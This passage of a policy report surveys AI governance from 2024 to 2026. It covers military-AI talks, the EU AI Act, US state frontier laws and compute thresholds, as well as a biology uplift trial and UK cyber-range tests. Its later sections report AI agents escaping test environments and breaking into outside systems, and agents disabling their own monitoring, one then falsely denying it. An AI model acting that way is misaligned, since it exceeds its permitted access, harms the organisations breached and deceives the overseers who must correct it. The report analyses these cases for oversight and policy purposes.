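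Existing law already applies to these weapons, as opponents of a treaty rightly point out, and an army that uses one indiscriminately breaks the law today. But this is a weaker argument against writing down specific limits. In more than a decade of talks, governments have interpreted the same general duties differently, and if each decides alone whether its weapons comply, outsiders have little to check.

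A treaty banning autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because an autonomous weapon can look identical to one under human control and differ only in its software, which an army could change overnight. The main military powers might also stay out. Løvold concludes that governments wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, where no single state could block them. Campaigners did this with landmines in the 1990s. More than 160 states joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and several European states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack.

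### Military AI beyond weapons

Three other initiatives, none of them binding, cover the uses that the CCW leaves out. The United States launched its Political Declaration in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. States that endorse it agree to measures that include testing their systems, training the people who use them and being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. A ministry that followed these measures would give a tool like the commander's some of the scrutiny that civilian law does not require of it. However, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States has suspended its work on the declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states.

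The Netherlands started the REAIM summits to widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons and to bring in companies. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 63 countries adopted a Blueprint for Action with 20 measures. China, India and Israel attended but did not adopt it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Organisers had not invited Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia has called the process "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group to impose its own solutions.

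The General Assembly does not have this membership problem. South Korea and the Netherlands have sponsored a resolution on military AI there every year since 2024. The 2025 version led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, where most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many of them wanted an open-ended working group. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), the newest version passed the First Committee on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour and provides for a "structured dialogue". This dialogue is still some way short of a working group with a mandate to draft rules.

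The three largest military powers have taken different positions. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution and stayed away from the June talks, arguing that deciding the future of AI at the UN violates national sovereignty. Russia also voted against the resolution but attended the talks. It suggested moving the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus and had been unable to meet formally that year because of an American objection. China voted in favour and supported a new process, but according to Just Security it is likely to be cautious in practice about anything that would limit its own advantages. A consensus rule might bring the United States and Russia into a new UN process, but it would also let them block it, as happened in the CCW.

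In June 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a centre on AI, peace and security. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had contributed money, so the American objection to UN rules has not extended to UN research. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes the centre's plan for "practical, voluntary guidelines" for industry. Geiss argues that design decisions determine whether a military system will be reliable and able to operate lawfully. The guidelines would at least address the stage at which a company prepares a civilian model for an army, although companies would be free to ignore them.

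### The G7, together and apart

The G7's Hiroshima principles and code for AI contain no specific language on defence, as Jagtiani and Sabatino (2024) point out in *G7-led Principles for Military AI Governance*. The texts' security provisions concentrate on malicious actors such as terrorists and criminals. In May 2024, Jagtiani, of the German Marshall Fund, and Sabatino, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, proposed that the G7 write shared principles for military AI.

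One proposal was for a task force with a one-year limit. It would first agree on what counts as military AI, including logistics and decision support as well as weapons, and then on the risks. Companies, engineers and civil society groups would help it map current uses. Later the G7 would develop standards, limit access to the technology for governments that did not follow the principles, and agree on rules for how AI systems signal an escalation of force, so that an adversary does not misread them.

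The case for common G7 principles on military AI rests largely on the group's influence. Its members accounted for almost 55 per cent of world defence spending in 2023 and host many of the largest arms companies. Six of the seven also belong to NATO and could introduce the principles there. A defence ministry could also demand that a supplier such as Mistral meet the shared requirements.

At their Apulia summit the following month, G7 leaders took the more modest step of recognising the need for a framework for responsible military use and encouraging more states to endorse the American declaration. All seven governments backed this position in the summit communiqué, but it relied on an initiative that the United States has since suspended.

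The G7 members' individual positions have diverged. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan joined Australia and South Korea in submitting to the CCW draft articles on autonomous weapons based on humanitarian law. By October 2026 the United States was the only G7 member among the five countries voting against the call for negotiations. No G7 member belonged to the seven-country group that led the push for a binding protocol. Canada, France, Germany and Britain endorsed the A Coruña text, but the United States did not.

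Jagtiani and Sabatino found that, of the G7 members, only Canada, France, Britain and the United States had a specific military AI strategy, though Japan's defence ministry published its first AI policy two months later. They thought the lack of a collective approach would make wider agreement harder to reach. Their proposal would now also have to overcome American reluctance. Any principles agreed without the United States would leave out the group's largest military power. Even if all seven members agreed, the principles would not bind China or Russia, and Russia already objects to small groups writing the rules.

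## National and regional laws on frontier models, 2024 to 2026

The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments let developers of civilian AI decide how thoroughly to test a model and whom to tell about the results. Since 2024, the EU, California and New York have made some of those commitments legally binding. The US federal government still relies mainly on cooperation, while Japan, Britain and Canada have been slower to legislate for frontier models. A developer's obligations therefore depend on where it does business and how much computation it used. In Europe, they may also depend on whether it releases the model.

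### The EU's duties on systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from products built with them. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles, lists criteria for this decision, such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

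Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 supplies many of the details of testing that the Act leaves open. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Hiroshima code called for attention to CBRN and cyber risks "as appropriate", while signatories of the European code must examine both, along with loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

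The code's central rule is that signatories assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Each company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, but the Commission can now ask how it reached its judgement and penalise it for a poor answer. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

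OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it meets the Act's requirements in another way.

Publishing a model's weights does not remove these duties. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes a partial exemption for open models that mostly reduces their developers' paperwork, but models with systemic risk do not qualify. The EU therefore regulates powerful models that anyone can download, which export controls do not cover. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw such a model, but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

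These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

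### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Office sent its first requests for information, about systemic risk, to more than 30 providers in August, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident that Google disclosed in September.

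OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests to leading developers covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

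On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations would be the first formal cases under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. They could fail early, because some lawyers doubt that the Act covers internal testing.

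The Act's text gives them good grounds for doubt. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes that a model used only inside a company is generally exempt if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Article 2(8) also exempts testing before release, except for "testing in real world conditions". That phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it does not fit an agent's escape well.

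Pistillo, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, explains how one could reach the opposite conclusion. Companies seldom use a bare model internally, because it can do little until they build it into a system with tools and permissions. The Act applies to systems that a developer puts into service, including those it supplies for its "own use in the Union". One of the Act's recitals treats the model inside such a system as placed on the market, so the duties on models apply too. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models and exempt those built on the most capable ones. The exemption for science would not help most companies, since it covers only models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research.

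Pistillo's argument is plausible but has weak points. The same recital exempts some purely internal processes, and a system that only staff in San Francisco use may not be in service "in the Union". According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines list some internal uses among the ways of placing a model on the market. That supports Pistillo's general approach but doesn't settle whether a safety test counts.

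The Commission may have a simpler case if the company later released the model. Arnold & Porter explain that the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its large pre-training run, so a developer's duties for a model on the market include how it contained the model during testing. It is less clear that any duty applies to a model the company never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's own report, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act.

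The uncertainty also affects reporting. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office. But if the duty to report depends on a company's plans for a model, the company might not have to tell the authorities about an equally damaging escape by a research prototype. This is hard to justify, because a break-in does the same harm to the organisation that suffers it whether or not the model has been released.

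### Federal cooperation and state duties in the United States

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 contains a voluntary framework through which developers can offer the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. Developers can also use it to ask whether a model under development is covered and to help choose the trusted partners that receive the model next. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

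The White House denied that this amounted to oversight of AI models and said such oversight "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). But the government used export controls against released models that same month, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to decline the invitation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry missed the Biden administration's approach.

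As of October, the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Britain's testing institute depends on the same American developers for early access, so a restriction on sharing could seriously damage its work.

The order deals more directly with people who misuse AI. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer illegally. This provision helps after an attack, if investigators can identify the attacker and bring them before a US court, but it doesn't require developers to make attacks harder.

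California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These risks include help with making weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

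Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that companies must share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and that the law protects whistleblowers. The law also explicitly requires the framework to cover risks from a large developer's "internal use" of its models, an issue that lawyers are disputing in the EU. Huxiu reports that development itself is a trigger under an Illinois measure, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws begin with deployment.

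California's SB 53 requires companies to have a safety policy that they write themselves, which is roughly what companies promised in Seoul, and sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It gives the state no power to approve or block a release. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). However, New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of identifying it, a much shorter deadline than California's. The law also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, according to Morrison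 Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write further rules.

Neither state exempts open-weight models. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating such models.

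### Japan, Britain, Canada and Italy

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and issue guidance. It contains no computing threshold or fines.

In July 2024 Britain's government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its testing institute works by agreement with developers. Canada came closer to legislating, but its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Faveri and colleagues reported signs later that year of a new bill focused on trust and data privacy. A bill limited to those subjects would do little about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

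Italy, like France and Germany, applies the EU's AI Act directly. Its own AI law, in force since October 2025, names national authorities and makes harmful deepfakes a crime, but it adds no further duties for frontier developers.

| | EU, including France, Germany and Italy | US federal government | California, and New York from 2027 | Japan, Britain and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the Commission can designate others | Classified test of cyber abilities | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | None in law |
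| Testing | Required | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Large developers follow their own published frameworks | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | To the AI Office, without undue delay | No duty in the order | California normally 15 days; New York 72 hours | No duty specific to frontier models |
| Internal use | Disputed | No duty; developers may offer access before release | California requires large developers to manage the risk | No specific rule |
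| Open weights | Full duties if the model has systemic risk | No separate rule | No exemption | No specific rule |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | None for declining to take part | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeat violations | None specific to frontier models |

### One model, two thresholds

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts. The usual formula is

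training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

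6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

This is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of the American states'. If the company puts the model on the European market, it must notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 does not count the same model as a frontier model, so it requires none of this, even if the model is very good at finding software flaws. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the company would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens, or add an equivalent amount of later training.

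The result depends on the model's design. Many developers use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters process each token, and the formula counts only those. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active at a time, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both thresholds, although the model could still store what it had learned in all 400 billion.

### Why training compute is a weaker sign of danger

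Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable. That is still broadly true of models built in the same way at the same time, but as methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. The new model would fall below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's skills with much less computation.

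Much of a model's performance now comes from computation after training, when it reasons at length or works as one of many agents. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. If an attacker used a thousand copies of the 400-billion-parameter model to probe a network, and each copy produced ten million tokens, the attack would take about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. This is less than 1/4,000 of the computation used to train the model, and none of it counts towards a threshold. The attack could still succeed, even if a single short answer from the same model would have been useless.

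The thresholds also fit specialised models badly. President Biden's order set a much lower reporting limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but neither the EU nor California has an equivalent. A model that can only design proteins is unlikely to count as general-purpose, so the AI Act's duties on systemic risk would probably not apply to it, even if it could help someone make a toxin.

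A fixed threshold can also become too broad. The European Commission estimated in early 2025 that training a model at the EU's threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. As chips get cheaper, more companies will exceed the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional.

Even so, regulators would struggle to do without a compute threshold, because developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance but can't test its abilities until the model exists. The EU's threshold is more defensible because it only creates a presumption, which the Commission or the developer can challenge with other evidence. The Commission can also amend the figure without a new law. The American federal test measures a dangerous ability directly, but it covers only cyberattacks.

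### For and against uniform rules

If an agent belonging to a large developer broke into hospitals in Albany, Los Angeles and Lyon in 2027, the company might have to report it to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and, under the code of practice, to the AI Office within five days. It would have to check three definitions of an incident while trying to contain the agent. Faveri and colleagues argue that overlapping, consistent rules would make trade easier, lower barriers for new companies and discourage "regulatory venue shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient place to operate.

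The best argument for uniform rules on dual-use risk is that harm crosses borders. The company in the compute example could release its model only in the United States, where it would have no obligations under California or New York law. An attacker in Ohio could then use the model against a hospital in Lyon. European rules would have kept the model off the European market without protecting the hospital.

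The danger is that governments will agree on weak rules. New York made its law more like California's partly by cutting the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation will cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and any later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. A draft bill in Congress in June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state AI laws, the law firm Pillsbury reports. If such a framework were as voluntary as the June order, the rules for American companies would become uniform because most of their legal duties would disappear. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom defended California's law as a blueprint for other states, particularly while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

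Under uniform rules, every jurisdiction would also make the same mistakes. If every G7 member adopted a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, none of their laws would automatically cover the 400-billion-parameter model. With different rules, one regulator might notice a danger that falls outside the others' definitions, and governments could compare what they learn from different deadlines, such as 72 hours and 15 days.

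Standardising the information that companies report would probably be more useful than standardising thresholds or penalties. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. A similar arrangement between the EU and the American states could let a developer send one incident report to several authorities, each of which could still ask for more information or impose its own fine.

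## Evidence of misuse and the gaps it exposed, 2025 to 2026

Governments wrote most of the rules and pledges described so far without much direct evidence of what AI could help people do. Before 2025, nobody had run a large trial of whether chatbots help beginners with real laboratory work, and before April 2026 no model had taken over even a small test network built by the British government. Researchers have since run such a trial, models have taken over much harder networks, and companies have disclosed a series of real incidents. The evidence supports different conclusions about biology and cyberattacks, which makes a single rule for all dual-use AI harder to justify.

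In a study published in November 2025, Boulanin and colleagues asked about fifteen specialists from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate their concern about several kinds of misuse from 0 to 5. Nine of 15 gave AI-assisted cyberattacks the top score, but only one of 14 gave it to physical attacks. On biological weapons, the study found that AI researchers worry that models remove the need for expert knowledge. Biosecurity specialists answer that an attacker also needs intent, money and practical skill, and that past state programmes found such weapons neither easy nor cheap to make.

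### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this disagreement directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught the participants methods or told them which materials to choose, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

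The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead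 have made success less likely.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what a beginner could do, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

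Participants had difficulty with errors in the models' answers and with manual skill, and better models would probably solve the first problem sooner. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong when participants asked for help with assembly. Newer tools trained on biological data already make fewer such mistakes, according to Hong and colleagues. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

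The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because most participants' work relied on systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and by November 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested beginners, who may not notice when a model is wrong, so someone with a year or two of training might have gained more. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles that their participants did not.

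The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers of the models tested, was one of the trial's two funders. The funders had seats on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the work began, which limits how selectively the results could be interpreted.

Ministers in Seoul in 2024 left open what it means for a model to "meaningfully assist" someone in making a biological weapon, and Hong and colleagues note that experts still do not agree. The definition matters because, in their trial, a regulator would have found some assistance by counting intermediate steps but none by counting completed workflows. Such trials are also too slow for a government to rely on when deciding whether a company may release a model next month. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, six months after the last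 session.

### Simulated networks, April to December 2026

Cyber tests are much faster, because the model can carry out the whole attack itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cyber ranges", which are mock company networks for models to attack. Its first range for a full takeover, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from initial exploration to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

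In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system.

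Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations, so more than one developer had a model that could do this. A newer version of Mythos Preview then solved both ranges, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The institute's earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed.

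| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no planted weakness) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
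| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and that its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

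Several test conditions helped the models. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public should not get the same results from the released versions. The network again had no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A company with a good monitoring team might well have caught them. But many hospitals, councils and small businesses have no such team, and few run networks as carefully secured as Zero Energy.

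A test by another organisation shows a smaller improvement. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large increase, but GPT-6 Astra still failed to solve well over half the challenges, so its perfect record on Zero Energy does not show that it can break into every system.

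The speed of the change may trouble regulators more than any single score. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, but its successor beat it in every completed run, so a rule based on the earlier result would have been wrong one model later. A range that took five months to build could distinguish the two newest models only by speed and cost, and a legal duty to test would achieve little if the available tests are too easy.

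### Who may test a model

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, using a version without cyber safeguards that ordinary customers could not access. Boulanin and colleagues identify poor conditions for independent testing as a gap, because companies' terms of use discourage outside researchers from attacking their models or make it practically impossible. They recommend that companies let vetted outsiders examine models without safety restrictions. The EU now requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but in most countries independent testers still depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

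Even a developer willing to test for misuse may not know what to look for. Before releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's testers concentrated on malicious code and misleading political content. They did not foresee that people would use the models to advertise a dubious medical product or play out racist fantasies. Outside testers with other backgrounds might have thought of different uses, though they would surely have missed some too.

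Boulanin and colleagues also find that the G7's Hiroshima code and the EU's code of practice give little concrete guidance on how to test, so developers must largely work out for themselves which risks to prioritize, how to measure them and which experts to employ. A large American company can hire virologists, but small and medium-sized firms told the researchers that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they lacked the staff for a full assessment.

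Independent experts and companies disagree about how much companies should publish. The experts want to know what each company tests, how it runs the tests and how the results affect its decisions. In a closed meeting with Boulanin and colleagues, company representatives replied that a detailed account of a biological test or a safeguard could help someone get round it. They preferred to share such details with each other and with government institutes. This is sensible for the most sensitive material, but it does not justify withholding basic facts about a test. AISI published its success rates, costs and test conditions for Zero Energy without revealing a method of attack.

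Participants in the same consultations also disagreed more broadly about who should make the rules. Large AI companies favoured light national regulation and voluntary pledges, and doubted that a UN body could react fast enough. Academics and campaigners wanted enforceable duties, and suspected that companies mostly feared the cost of complying. People working on AI in countries that develop little AI themselves were more supportive of an international regime. Boulanin and colleagues mostly side with those who want governments to step in. They call responsible development a collective action problem, in which all companies would benefit if everyone took care, but each has a reason to release its model first.

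### Open weights

If GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards prove inadequate, OpenAI can strengthen them or stop serving the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition of the assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, identifies this as a distinct problem. Users of open models can also remove safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody monitors them. The report also recognises that open models greatly benefit research and business, especially for people with fewer resources.

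AISI switched off safeguards for its tests. An attacker using a closed model would have to get past them, but if someone published an equally capable open-weight model, any user with some technical skill could remove its safeguards and run it much as AISI did.

The biology trial gives some support to the case against restricting open weights. Its participants also used models without the usual filters, roughly as they could with an open-weight model, and were not significantly better at completing the work. On the evidence so far, the case for restriction is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although a trial with current models could change that. The NTIA found too little evidence to restrict open weights, but it was judging far less capable models, so its advice to keep the option open holds up better today than that finding.

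Boulanin and colleagues find the fears on both sides of the debate over open release plausible, and make no recommendation for or against it. Open models could help armed groups and weaker armies catch up, for instance by giving commercial drones new abilities. Restricting access could deepen resentment between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not, and push some of those without it to exert pressure in other ways. They point out that both effects have already begun. Criminals have misused open-source AI, and China responded to American chip controls partly by sponsoring a UN resolution critical of multilateral export controls.

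Ukrainian forces have relied heavily on modified civilian technology in the war with Russia, and Boulanin and colleagues report that this has made several European governments less worried about military uses of civilian products. Governments that have seen cheap, adaptable technology help a friendly country defend itself may be reluctant to restrict it.

Boulanin and colleagues advise academics to consider options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A researcher can leave out sensitive details or release a version with reduced abilities. A model developer could similarly offer a new model as a service first and publish the weights after defenders have used it to fix their own systems. This would give defenders more time, but the later release would still be irreversible. It would also depend on the developer's willingness to wait, since neither export law nor the Hiroshima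 code requires a delay.

### Incidents and who hears about them

Criminals were already using AI in serious attacks in 2025. Boulanin and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from that August about a group that used Claude for large-scale theft and extortion. The model chose which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and wrote threatening notes, work that would otherwise have required more people and skill. The public knows about this because Anthropic investigated the misuse and decided to publish its findings.

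In 2026, companies also had to report on the conduct of their own agents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

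Nineteen cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI chose what counted as a case and when to publish it. A competitor that has published fewer cases may have had fewer incidents or may have disclosed less about them. If all companies had to use a common definition, regulators could at least compare the companies, and could also see whether the same failure was occurring at several of them at once.

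In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government was not told until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Had the effects been worse, Australian officials could not have acted to limit the damage until September.

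Existing reporting rules did not fit this case. European, Californian and New York laws set deadlines for companies to inform authorities in those places, but not in Australia. The voluntary Hiroshima code does not specify which country's authorities a developer should tell, and the alert system in the Paris Declaration of autumn 2026 came too late to help. Company representatives suggested to Boulanin and colleagues that national AI institutes could serve as formal reporting channels. Australia belongs to the international network of these institutes, so a report to the American or British institute could in principle have reached the Australian government, but the network's members have no known duty to pass such reports on.

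Some analysts would not leave detection to developers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) finds that most safety work takes place before release and that few people watch how systems behave afterwards. It proposes an international monitoring body independent of the AI companies.

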